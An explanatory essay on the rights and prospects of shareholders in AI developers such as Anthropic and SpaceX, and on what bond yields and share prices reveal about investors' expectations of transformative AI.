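# How shareholders of AI developers can secure returns and control when firms pursue transformative AI

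## What a share in an AI developer entitles its holder to

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It gives its holder a claim on whatever remains after the company has paid its staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes. Companies sell shares to raise money, and in 2026 two developers of advanced AI, SpaceX and Anthropic, sold theirs to the public for the first time. Some buyers hope to profit from AI far more capable than today's. Even if the firm succeeds, they may not receive those profits, because other people decide what it does with its money.

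In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, sold $28.7 billion of notes, which are a form of debt, and $12.4 billion of stock (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Noteholders are promised stated sums on stated dates and can sue if Alphabet misses a payment, whereas shareholders are promised no sum or repayment date. Noteholders are also paid first if Alphabet fails, which may leave shareholders with nothing. But however well Alphabet does, noteholders get only what they were promised, and the rest belongs to the shareholders. Someone who expects AI to make a developer enormously rich therefore has reason to prefer its shares to its debt.

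Shareholders have a claim on a company's profits, but the company need not pay those profits out. According to SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), holders of common stock have a right to "such dividends as may be declared from time to time by the board". The company does not default if the board never declares one. SpaceX also told buyers that it expects to keep all future earnings to finance growth and does not foresee paying cash dividends. If the company winds up, common stockholders split what remains after it has paid its liabilities and the holders of any preferred stock, which ranks ahead of common stock.

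### Money and votes

Shares carry cash-flow rights and voting rights. Cash-flow rights give shareholders a claim on dividends, buybacks and whatever remains if someone buys the firm or it winds up. Voting rights give them a say in electing directors and approving major changes. In the simplest company, every share has one vote and an equal claim on the profits, so someone who owns 10% of the shares has 10% of both.

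Many large technology companies depart from this by issuing several share classes with different voting and cash-flow rights under the company's charter. The Next Web (2026) named Meta and Alphabet among them and described SpaceX's version as more extreme than usual. SpaceX's Class A shares, which it sold to the public, have one vote each, while its Class B shares have ten votes each and receive the same dividends. SpaceX said that after its offering, Class A would make up about 56% of all shares but have 11.5% of the votes. Elon Musk, its chief executive, would own roughly 46% of all shares and hold 83.6% of the votes.

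That makes Musk the controller, meaning the person or body that can decide how a firm is run, whatever share of the profits it owns. A buyer of Class A stock is an outside shareholder, with no special right over the firm's decisions. Only the Class B holders can remove Musk from his posts. A group of fund overseers pointed out that he "can only be fired if he votes against himself" in a letter that Fortune (2026) reported before the listing.

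Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes three classes of stock that carry voting rights of some kind but no economic rights.

Votes matter even to a shareholder who only wants money. A controller with 46% of the shares receives 46 cents of every dollar paid in dividends, which gives him a reason to pay them. But he may gain more than 46 cents from a dollar that reaches him another way, such as through a deal with another company he owns. SpaceX listed conflicts of interest with Musk and his other businesses among the risks of buying its shares.

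### How a holder gets paid

There are five ways to turn a share into money.

- The company pays a dividend, so much per share. Alphabet does this, although Lange (2026), in *Alphabet Stock Drops 12%. Can Its Dividend Survive the AI Spending Boom?*, questioned whether the payments would last.
- The company buys back some of its own shares. Holders who sell get cash, and holders who stay own a larger percentage of the firm.
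- Another investor buys the share. Anthropic's stock closed at just over $97 on its first day of trading, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, against the $83 that buyers in the offering had paid. Anyone who sold at the close made about 17%, and all of it came from the next buyer.
- Another company takes over the whole firm. The buyer may pay in cash or in its own shares. SpaceX bought Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 entirely with stock, in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion, so xAI's owners exchanged one set of shares for another.
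- The firm liquidates: it sells its assets, pays its debts and divides the remainder. Firms usually do this when they have failed, and then there is seldom much to divide.

Shareholders receive cash from a continuing firm only through dividends and buybacks, not from profit itself. Alphabet earned $26.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) was minus $9.1 billion. Capital spending had reached a record $51.4 billion, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). This spending may make shareholders richer if the new equipment earns back more than it cost, but in that quarter Alphabet was drawing money from investors to help pay for its expansion.

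A holder's percentage of the firm can also fall when the company issues new shares to others, which is called dilution. SpaceX's charter allows 36.1 billion Class A shares, and about 7.4 billion were to be outstanding after the offering, leaving room to issue many more. Dilution harms existing holders if the company issues the new shares for less than they are worth, but not if it gets a fair price, since it then owns the cash it received.

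### What the claim is worth

Economists value a share by adding up the payouts that buyers expect from it and discounting each one for the time until it arrives:

P = D₁/(1+r) + D₂/(1+r)² + D₃/(1+r)³ + …

or, more briefly, P = Σ Dₜ/(1+r)ᵗ. Here P is today's price, Dₜ is the payout that buyers expect in year t, and r is the yearly return they could get on something equally risky. At an r of 10%, a payout of $100 ten years from now is worth $100/(1.1)¹⁰, or about $39, today.

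Distant dividends matter even to an investor who plans to sell next year, because the sale price depends on what the next buyer expects to receive. That buyer values the share in the same way. However many times the share changes hands, its value depends on payouts by the company, or by someone who takes it over, unless each buyer is simply counting on a later one to pay more.

A hypothetical AI developer pays a dividend of $1 a share each year for ten years and then, once its technology has matured, $30 a year forever. At a discount rate of 10%, the first ten dividends are worth about $6 today and the later ones about $116. The share is worth about $122, and 95% of that comes from dividends paid more than ten years from now.

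A share valued this way can easily lose value even if the firm's current business doesn't change. If the big dividends start five years later than planned, and the share pays $1 a year in the meantime, it is worth $79. If they start on time but buyers want a return of 12% a year instead of 10%, it is worth $86.

Anyone who bought SpaceX shares at the expected offering price of $135 was paying for profits that did not yet exist. That price valued the company at about $1.77 trillion, though it had lost $4.9 billion in 2025. Rockets and satellite internet account for part of the valuation, so it is not a clean measure of hopes for AI.

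### Transformative AI and the firms that might build it

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by replacing most human work. A system with that impact qualifies whether or not it resembles a human mind. The definition does not cover who would receive the resulting income.

At least one company with public shareholders has a business plan that points in this direction. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes Anthropic's core plan as recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI. On his reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it.

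In December 2026, the public can buy shares in four of the main American AI developers. Alphabet and Meta have been publicly traded for many years, and both also run very large advertising businesses. SpaceX went public in June. It has owned xAI, which makes the Grok models, since 2 February 2026, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so people who buy its shares are investing in its rocket business as well as in xAI.

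Of the companies with publicly traded shares, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes closest to a pure investment in AI. On 17 November it was offering 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. A day later it priced 980 million shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November under the symbol ANT. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX had raised, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy more shares, which brought the total sold to 1.127 billion.

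OpenAI is still private. In June it announced that it had filed confidentially for a listing, but warned that "it may be a while" (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Meanwhile it has kept raising money privately, reportedly including $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The most recent account is from a minor outlet, EconoTimes. Its 1 December article, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, puts the listing in the first half of 2027 and the sum OpenAI is seeking at no more than $20 billion.

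Until OpenAI goes public, most people can invest in it only indirectly, by buying shares in a listed company that has a stake, such as Microsoft or SoftBank. The prices of those shares depend on many things besides OpenAI.

### Paying first

Buyers in Anthropic's offering paid about $93.5 billion. Just under $2 billion went to existing holders who were selling shares, and the rest, less the banks' fees, went to Anthropic, which also sold shares in a private placement at the same time (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic can spend the money now, while the buyers hold a claim on payouts with no fixed size or date.

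Investors in an AI developer face a commitment problem because they pay first and the firm performs later, when it may no longer have a reason to keep its promise. Every company that sells shares has some version of this problem. Ordinary companies keep their promises partly because they expect to need investors again, and investors who feel cheated will charge more next time or stay away. OpenAI still needs investors. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and according to EconoTimes it lowered both figures because too few investors were interested. A developer whose AI earned more than the company could spend would not need to raise money again, so it would lose this reason to keep its promises.

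For a shareholder to come out ahead, then, four things have to hold:

1. The price paid was not too high.
2. The firm earns the money.
3. The controller pays it out.
4. If the controller does not, someone can enforce the claim.

Enforcement matters only where the controller refuses, so it works as a backstop. Go back to the invented developer and suppose there is an even chance that it ever earns enough for the $30 dividends. If the controller would certainly pay them, the share is worth about $64. Now suppose the controller would pay willingly with a probability of 60%, and that a court or some other body could force payment in a quarter of the remaining cases. The value drops to $47. Without any enforcement it is $41. (These probabilities are made up. The point is that doubts about the controller can take a large bite out of the price even when the technology is going exactly as hoped.)

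Multiplying the numbers like this probably overstates the share's value, because it treats the firm's success and the controller's willingness to pay as unrelated. The controller may well be less willing to pay if the firm succeeds, since a developer needs new investors least in the future where it earns the most. A buyer should ask how likely payment is in that future in particular.

Buyers who expect this can protect themselves by paying less. Before the listing, Axios's *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares lower because it is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the people the firm affects. The shares sold above the estimated range and rose on the first day. Investors may still have applied a discount, since nobody can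 observe what the shares would have sold for if the company had an ordinary charter and one vote per share.

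## What interest rates say about expectations of transformative AI

Someone who buys an AI developer's shares in the hope of transformative AI may overpay if the price already reflects other investors' expectations of it. Share prices are a poor guide to what investors expect, partly because faster growth may raise them while a risk of extinction lowers them. Inflation-protected US Treasury bonds (TIPS) are simpler to interpret because they pay fixed amounts of purchasing power on fixed dates, whichever company builds the AI and whoever controls it. The yield on a TIPS, the yearly return to someone who buys it today and holds it to maturity, is a real interest rate, meaning the interest rate minus expected inflation.

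Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued in *AGI and the EMH* that real interest rates would be far higher if investors expected transformative AI soon. The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, holds that prices already reflect all public information. The three explained the economics more fully later that year in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

### Why expected riches and expected extinction both raise rates

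Chow and colleagues consider one case in which AI does what people want and world output grows by more than 30% a year, and another in which AI doesn't do what people want and humanity dies out.

Growth of 30% a year would make people almost fourteen times richer in ten years. Someone who expects that has little reason to save now, since an extra $1,000 will mean much less to them by then. They save less or borrow against the income they expect. With fewer lenders and more borrowers, interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend. Rates rise as soon as people expect the growth, which may be years before it starts.

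People who expect to die within ten years also have little reason to save, so fear of extinction raises interest rates. A high rate could therefore suggest that investors expect AI to change the world, but it would not show whether they expect rapid growth or extinction.

### The formula

Take someone deciding whether to spend a dollar now or lend it for a year at a real rate of r. Lending brings 1 + r dollars next year. But they will enjoy that money only if they survive, they care somewhat less about next year than about this one, and each dollar will matter less to them if they are richer by then. The interest rate settles where the typical lender is indifferent:

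u′(C₀) = β · s · (1 + r) · E[u′(C₁)]

Here C₀ and C₁ are consumption this year and next, and u′ is the value to the lender of one more dollar. β is the weight the lender puts on next year, s is their chance of surviving until then, and E is the average over possible outcomes.

To get something easier to use, economists usually assume that a 1% rise in consumption lowers the value of an extra dollar by about θ%, and that growth follows a bell curve. Taking logarithms then gives:

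r ≈ ρ + θg + p − ½θ²v

- ρ is impatience, the preference for having things sooner.
- θ is aversion to uneven consumption. The higher it is, the more people want to shift money from rich years to poor ones.
- g is the expected growth of consumption per person.
- p is the yearly chance of extinction. (Chow and colleagues fold it into ρ.)
- v is the variance of growth, a measure of how uncertain it is.

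With impatience of 1%, a θ of 1, no risk of extinction and certain growth of 2%, the real rate is 1% + 2% = 3%. If growth were certain to be 30%, the real rate would be 31%. If growth stayed at 2% but people saw a 5% chance of extinction each year, the rate would be 8%.

The 31% figure depends heavily on θ. Chow and colleagues cite a range for 1/θ that puts θ between 0.5 and 5, so 30% growth implies a real interest rate between 16% and 151%. Even 16% is far above any real rate in recent American history.

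The last term lowers the rate, because people who are unsure about the future save more in case it turns out badly. If growth has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the term lowers the rate by half a percentage point when θ is 1 and by two points when θ is 2. So news about AI that raised expected growth could still lower interest rates if it also made growth uncertain enough.

### How well it fits the past

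Earlier researchers mostly estimated real rates by taking the yield on an ordinary bond and subtracting a guess at expected inflation, often based on past inflation. Chow and colleagues mainly used inflation-linked bonds from several countries, which need no such guess. They subtracted the cost of insuring against default from the bonds' yields and compared the result with ten-year growth forecasts that the survey firm Consensus Economics collected from professional forecasters.

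Where forecasters expected growth to be one percentage point higher, the ten-year real rate was about 0.6 points higher. The paper treats changes over time as stronger evidence, because errors in measuring the level of rates affect them less. When expected growth rose by one point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 point.

Real interest rates tend to rise with expected growth, as the theory predicts, but the relationship is weak. Changes in expected growth accounted for at most 10% of the variation in changes in real rates, and for only 1% or 2% in several of the comparisons. Other factors ordinarily move rates far more. The paper argues that a jump to 30% growth would be large enough to outweigh them, which seems right if the relationship holds so far outside the data. If real rates rise by half a percentage point for each percentage point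 of expected growth, an increase from 2% to 30% would add 14 points to the real rate, but no country in the data had growth forecasts anywhere near 30%.

Evidence on how the prospect of extinction would affect saving has to come from studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their expected lives. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results support the idea that people invest less in the future when they expect to die sooner, although skipping college is only one way of doing so. They may understate the effect of extinction, because someone who expects to die young can still save for their children, while extinction would leave no heirs.

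Fast growth might also leave interest rates unchanged. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing", and Chow and colleagues had already conceded something similar. If AI brings goods that don't exist today, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, extra money may stay just as valuable to people who are already rich, so they will keep saving. The same would be true if people cared only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. In both cases, fear of extinction would still push rates up.

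### What a low rate rules out

When Chow and colleagues published *AGI and the EMH*, real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. The paper offered two interpretations. Either investors are right that transformative AI is unlikely within those 30 to 50 years, or the market is badly wrong and rates will rise once investors notice.

A low rate is also compatible with investors who think that transformative AI may well come but are far from sure. Suppose they believe that growth will either jump to 30% in five years' time or stay at 2% forever. Impatience is 1% and θ is 1, as before. The price of a bond with a single payment at the end is then a weighted average of what it would be worth in each case, which leads to these yearly real yields:

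| Chance of 30% growth from year five | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 14.3% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 17.0% | 26.3% |

A 10% chance of the biggest economic change in history adds less than half a point to the 30-year yield. Even a 50% chance adds only 2.3 points, and it could not add more however rich people expected to become. If the boom comes, the bond's payment is almost worthless to its owner. But there is still an even chance that it doesn't come, so the bond keeps half its value. Extinction works the same way, since a payment to the dead is worth nothing. (The numbers are invented, but this limit doesn't depend on them.)

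A low 30-year interest rate is strong evidence against investors being nearly certain of transformative AI, but weak evidence against their giving it a one-in-ten chance. The ten-year rate is more useful for AI that might arrive soon, because the effect is spread over fewer years.

In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a March interview, Halperin argued that investors don't seem to be predicting 30% growth "with any strong degree of confidence". Halperin added that 5% growth would be astounding by past standards but hard to detect from interest rates.

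### Whether anyone would correct a mistaken rate

Some early readers of *AGI and the EMH* objected that traders in 2023 weren't thinking about transformative AI at all. Prices can reflect only what investors have thought about. Share prices are informative about companies because analysts study companies' products and managers in detail. If hardly anyone at a bond fund had ever estimated the probability of explosive growth or extinction, bond prices reflected no such estimate, high or low. These readers pointed to early 2020, when share prices began to fall only after many people had concluded that a pandemic was coming.

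Defenders of the argument replied that this objection restates the second reading. Anyone who says that traders have overlooked public information is saying that the market is inefficient, and should explain why nobody profits from the mistake. In principle, a trader could easily profit by borrowing at the low long-term rate or by selling inflation-protected bonds short, which means borrowing bonds, selling them, and hoping to buy them back later at a lower price.

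Shorting long-term bonds pays off only if other investors change their minds fairly soon. Take a 30-year bond that makes a single payment of $100 in today's money. At a real yield of 3% it sells for about $41. If the yield rises to 6% within a year, the price falls to about $18 and the short seller makes $23, less fees. If the yield is still 3% after ten years, the price has risen to $55 and the short seller has lost $14 plus ten years of fees, even if transformative AI arrives the year after.

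Betting on extinction has a worse problem. Other investors might recognise the danger only weeks beforehand, when the trader would have little use for the profit, or they might never recognise it. A trader who expects immense abundance has a milder version of this problem, because the winnings arrive when everyone is rich. Mispricing could therefore last for a long time even if investors act sensibly.

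Chow and colleagues can answer that interest rates don't depend on short sellers alone. People who expect AI to make them rich or kill them can save less, and they benefit from doing so whether or not market prices ever move to reflect their view. This reply has merit, but it requires many such people. A few thousand AI researchers who stopped saving for retirement would not visibly affect the market for US government debt.

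Anyone who bet on higher real rates at the start of 2023 was right. The ten-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and is now close to 3%, though AI may have had little to do with the increase.

### Bond yields around model releases

If bond investors ignored AI, yields should not move systematically when a major new model is released. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests this using the 15 flagship model releases with complete data from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. It measures how far US Treasury yields moved between 15 trading days before each release and 15 trading days after. The window starts before the release because some outsiders try new models before the public does.

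On average, long-term yields fell by more than 12 basis points, or 0.12 percentage points. Most of the fall began about a week before the release, and yields were still lower three weeks after it. Yields on inflation-protected bonds and company bonds fell too.

To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi picked 15 random trading days, calculated the average change around them, and repeated this 5,000 times. For bonds of ten years or longer, only about 2% or 3% of the draws produced a change as large as the real one. When the window was five days on each side instead of 15, 11% or 12% did, which researchers don't normally count as significant.

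Under a version of the formula, the fall in yields means that investors may have lowered their forecast of annual growth by about 0.07 percentage points per release (if θ is 2), their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.13 points per release, or some mixture of the two. An extreme outcome is either extinction or an abundance so great that money stops mattering, and bond prices can't be used to tell them apart. Greater uncertainty about growth would also lower yields, but it should affect the longest bonds most, and the study found no such pattern.

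These are strange conclusions to draw from steadily improving AI models. The implied drop in investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome is also very large. It adds up to almost two percentage points over 15 releases, so their estimate would have had to start above 2% a year, and the real interest rate would have had to be correspondingly high.

The small number of releases is a serious weakness. Fifteen windows of 30 trading days add up to 450 days, out of only about 500 in the two years. The windows overlap, and they include most of what happened to the American economy in that time. GPT-4 and the first Claude were released four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which was reason enough for investors to rush into safe bonds. Andrews and Farboodi had also expected unusually large moves in either direction, depending on whether a model impressed people, but the moves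 were of ordinary size and tended to go the same way.

The July 2026 revision of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* addresses some of this. It covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025 and uses a regression to separate the effects of releases whose windows overlap. Across all 30, the fall in bond yields is significant for the 15-day window but not for a 30-day one, after a correction for testing many bonds at once.

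They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The typical forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17 and showed no significant change around the 13. The fall around the 17 holds up in most of their checks. It stands out against yield changes around Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and Treasury auctions, and leaving out any single release makes little difference. Leaving out certain sets of two or three releases still shows a fall, but one that is not statistically significant.

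The fall in yields is probably not a coincidence, although 17 events are not many. But in the simple version of the theory, news that transformative AI is coming sooner should raise yields. If such news lowers them instead, low yields don't show that investors think transformative AI is far away.

### Why good news about AI might lower yields

The formula describes a typical person who gets an average share of the growth, which real investors may not expect to get. An office worker who thinks AI will take their job has good reason to save more, however fast the economy grows. With impatience of 1% and a θ of 1, someone who expects their own consumption to shrink by 1% a year will lend at a real rate of zero. If such people hold most of the safe bonds, rates can fall even while growth rises sharply.

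Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built two models in which AI replaces most human work, and they predict opposite changes in interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete for wealth before AI arrives because their wealth will determine their share of what AI produces, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%. In the later model, whose abstract was reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Since reasonable assumptions can produce opposite results, there is good reason not to treat any interest rate as a direct measure of AI timelines.

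The gains might also go to people who are already wealthy and save most of any extra income. Some of those savings would go into government bonds, which would push yields down. Most people could still expect to become richer in this case. Andrews and Farboodi discuss this possibility alongside Maresca's model, and also mention a model by Andrew Chen in which investors value assets that would still pay them in an AI disaster.

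A different explanation, from Kung, Lustig and Paron's *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), is that AI makes the US government a safer borrower, because tax revenue rises with economic growth but much of public spending doesn't. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would make the government's debt worth $1.3 trillion more, because more tax revenue would back it. Investors who expected this would accept a lower yield.

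If that were the main reason, the cost of insuring against an American default should have fallen around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the price of five-year default insurance. They also found that the gap between company and government yields did not widen around the releases that moved forecasts earlier, as it should have if only government debt had become safer. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since AI could be making companies look safer as well.

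Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their developer can run or license, and rose around the release of open models, which anyone can download. This would make sense if investors expect closed models to enrich a few owners and open models to spread the gains. But splitting an already small set of releases into two groups makes it easier to find patterns by chance.

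None of these explanations accounts for why yields didn't rise when a release disappointed forecasters. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the disappointing releases weren't really bad news. Around the time of those releases, forecasters on average became slightly more confident that AI would match humans before 2040, even as they pushed back their date for one definition of general AI.

### Real rates in late 2026

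Ten-year TIPS yielded 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), and Lange (2026) reported 2.95% four days later in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*. For the 30-year bond, the investment writer David Kotok gave 3.02% on 20 August in *The Scott Bessent Trade* (2026) and about 2.95% on 24 September in a second edition. Back in March, the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, which Halperin called the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the normal historical range.

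Several things besides hopes for AI push these rates up:

- *Public debt.* Kung and colleagues cite official projections that US government debt will grow from about 100% of yearly output to 172% by 2055. The government has to attract lenders for all of it.
- *Trade conflict.* Rachel (2025), in _What Next for r*?_, estimated that if Asian exporters and oil producers put less of their money into Western assets, real rates might rise by about half a percentage point. More government borrowing to pay for Social Security might add about the same again.
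- *Central banks.* Halperin thinks that the fight against inflation probably explains most of the rise since the pandemic.
- *Borrowing by AI companies.* Halperin also thinks that this is probably raising rates already, and mentioned a Meta bond of about $27 billion. Alphabet's sale of notes in the third quarter is a more recent case.

AI companies' borrowing reflects a weaker belief about AI than the one the formula concerns. A company will borrow to build data centres if it expects to earn more than the interest, which only requires AI to be profitable.

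Estimating the probability of transformative AI from today's yield requires knowing what the yield would be without AI, which nobody can observe. In the earlier invented case, growth might jump to 30% in five years' time. If the ten-year real rate would otherwise be 2%, a yield of 2.95% is consistent with investors giving the jump about a 12% chance. If the rate would otherwise be 1%, the chance is about 24%, and if it would be 3%, the chance is zero. All three baseline rates are plausible, so the yield doesn't show whether investors ignore transformative AI or take it fairly seriously.

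It is much harder to reconcile with the boldest forecasts. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of the update's contributors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

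Those are forecasts of what AI can do, and the economy might take years to catch up. But even if growth took until the end of 2031 to reach 30%, investors who gave this an even chance would want a ten-year real yield of nearly 8%. The actual yield is about five percentage points lower, and most of the other forces on the list should be raising it. Someone who buys AI shares because they agree with the AI Futures Project therefore disagrees with the typical bond investor about when the AI will arrive, how much growth it will bring, or who will get the money.

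## What share prices say about expectations of transformative AI

Buying shares in companies that might build transformative AI is a more obvious way to bet on it than shorting government bonds, and many investors have done so. A private funding round valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Caproasia's *United States AI Research Startup Anthropic Files for United States IPO* (2026), and another valued it at $965 billion in May. The IPO price set in November, $83 a share, valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has promised but not yet issued, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

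Prices like these don't necessarily show that investors expect transformative AI, because investors would pay as much if they merely expected Anthropic to become another Microsoft. Some may also accept a poor average return on AI shares because the shares would pay off if AI eliminated their income.

### Why a high price is ambiguous

In an appendix to *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish called it "simply futile" to work out expectations about AI from share prices.

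Their main reason is the risk of extinction. Fear of extinction and hope of rapid growth both raise interest rates, but they push share prices in opposite directions, since shares are worthless if everyone dies. An investor who becomes more confident that transformative AI is coming, but also more afraid of it, may not be willing to pay more for Alphabet shares.

A company that builds safe transformative AI might not earn much from it. Chow and colleagues thought it extremely plausible that a government would try to take over such a company, and when they were writing, OpenAI limited its investors' returns.

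The winner may also be a company whose shares the public can't buy, as OpenAI and Anthropic both were in early 2023. One reader replied that OpenAI's success would show up in Microsoft's share price. Microsoft was about to invest $10 billion in OpenAI and would reportedly receive at most $105 billion back, which the reader thought should add $1 trillion, or about 60%, to Microsoft's value. Another reader pointed out that this treated a one-off total as yearly revenue. The $105 billion was about 6% of Microsoft's value. The shares rose about 1% when Microsoft announced the deal, which is an ordinary day's movement. Private ownership is less of a problem now that Anthropic and xAI's owner are listed, though OpenAI is still private.

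Finally, transformative AI would raise the discount rate as well as profits, for the same reasons it would raise interest rates. If a company earns the same profit every year and the discount rate rises from 5% to 15%, that annual profit has to triple to keep the share price the same.

For the stock market as a whole, the outcome depends on θ, people's aversion to uneven consumption. If dividends grow at the same rate g as the economy, the price of a share is next year's dividend divided by r − g. Ignoring risk, the real interest rate r is ρ + θg, where ρ is impatience, so:

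P/D = 1 / (ρ + (θ − 1)g)

With impatience of 3%, doubling the growth rate has these effects on the price-dividend ratio, which is a share's price divided by its yearly dividend:

| θ | Growth of 2% | Growth of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 20 | 14 |

Faster growth raises share prices if θ is below 1 and lowers them if θ is above 1. Economists' estimates of θ fall on both sides of 1. The appendix reverses the condition on θ, but its conclusion that faster growth could raise or lower prices is correct.

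The ambiguity is greatest for the market as a whole. The profits of a developer of transformative AI might grow far faster than the economy, in which case its shares could rise even as most others fell.

### What would justify $1.5 trillion

Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that buyers of Anthropic's shares want a return of 10% a year and that the company pays them nothing for ten years. The second assumption is realistic for at least the early part of the decade. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Anthropic will probably spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

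With no payouts, the whole return has to come from a higher share price. The company must be worth $1.5 trillion × (1.1)¹⁰, or about $3.9 trillion, in 2036. If investors then value it at 25 times yearly earnings, it must be earning about $156 billion a year, or about $122 billion in today's money if inflation is 2.5% a year.

At least one company already earns more than that. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, earned $65.3 billion in the quarter to 25 October, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that pace it would earn $261 billion a year. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put Apple's market value at $5.1 trillion, Microsoft's at $3.8 trillion and Nvidia's at $3.6 trillion.

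So buyers at the offer price would get their 10% if Anthropic became about as valuable as Microsoft is now. That would be extraordinary for a company founded in 2021, but it wouldn't require AI to replace most human work. $156 billion is well under 1% of the world's wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars a year.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Value needed in 2036 | Yearly profit needed |
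|---|---|---|
| As above | $3.9 trillion | $156 billion |
| Buying at the first day's close, when Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $182 billion |
| Required return of 15% | $6.1 trillion | $243 billion |
| 14 times earnings instead of 25 | $3.9 trillion | $278 billion |

The last row uses a multiple of 25 times earnings, roughly what investors now pay for Nvidia if its latest quarter is typical. At that multiple, Anthropic would need to earn slightly more than Nvidia does today. Paying that much in 2036 would make sense only if investors still expected fast growth. The required value would be higher if Anthropic issued many more shares before then.

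Investors with very different beliefs could all value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Some might be confident that it will be worth $3.9 trillion in 2036. Others might see a 90% chance that it will be worth $1 trillion, a large loss for them, and a 10% chance that transformative AI will make it worth $30 trillion. The average is $3.9 trillion in both cases, but only the second group is necessarily betting on transformative AI.

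Anthropic's first day of trading is another reason for caution. Its shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed at $97.17, though investors can't have learned much about the future of AI in those few hours.

### AI shares as insurance

Investors might pay a lot for AI shares without expecting them to do especially well. An office worker, for example, might think there is a small chance that AI will destroy most of the value of their skills. AI companies would probably do well if that happened, so owning their shares would offset part of the worker's loss. The worker might buy them even if other shares earned more on average, just as people buy fire insurance although most of them will pay more in premiums than they ever claim.

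Chen (2026) builds this idea into a model in *Hedging the Singularity*. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce. If one happens, total consumption rises, but most of the gain goes to the owners of private AI companies, and the typical investor ends up poorer. Investors would like to insure themselves by buying founders' stakes and shares in start-ups, including start-ups that don't exist yet. Since they can't, they bid up the AI shares that are for sale.

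The price-dividend ratio for either kind of share is:

P/D = A / (1 − A)

A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − ξ) × (φ(1 + η))^(−γ) × Γ]

A is the factor by which a dividend's value today shrinks for each extra year of waiting, so the price is A + A² + A³ + …, which adds up to A/(1 − A). The other symbols, with the paper's values, are:

- β = 0.96 is the weight that investors put on next year compared with this one.
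- g = 2% is economic growth in a year without a singularity.
- γ = 4 is aversion to uneven consumption, called θ in the formulas above.
- p is the yearly chance of a singularity.
- ξ is the chance that a singularity, if it comes, kills everyone.
- η = 0.5 means that a singularity raises total consumption by 50%.
- φ = 0.5 means that it halves the typical investor's share of total consumption.
- Γ is the factor by which a singularity multiplies the share's dividends: 3.2 for AI shares and 1.2 for other shares.

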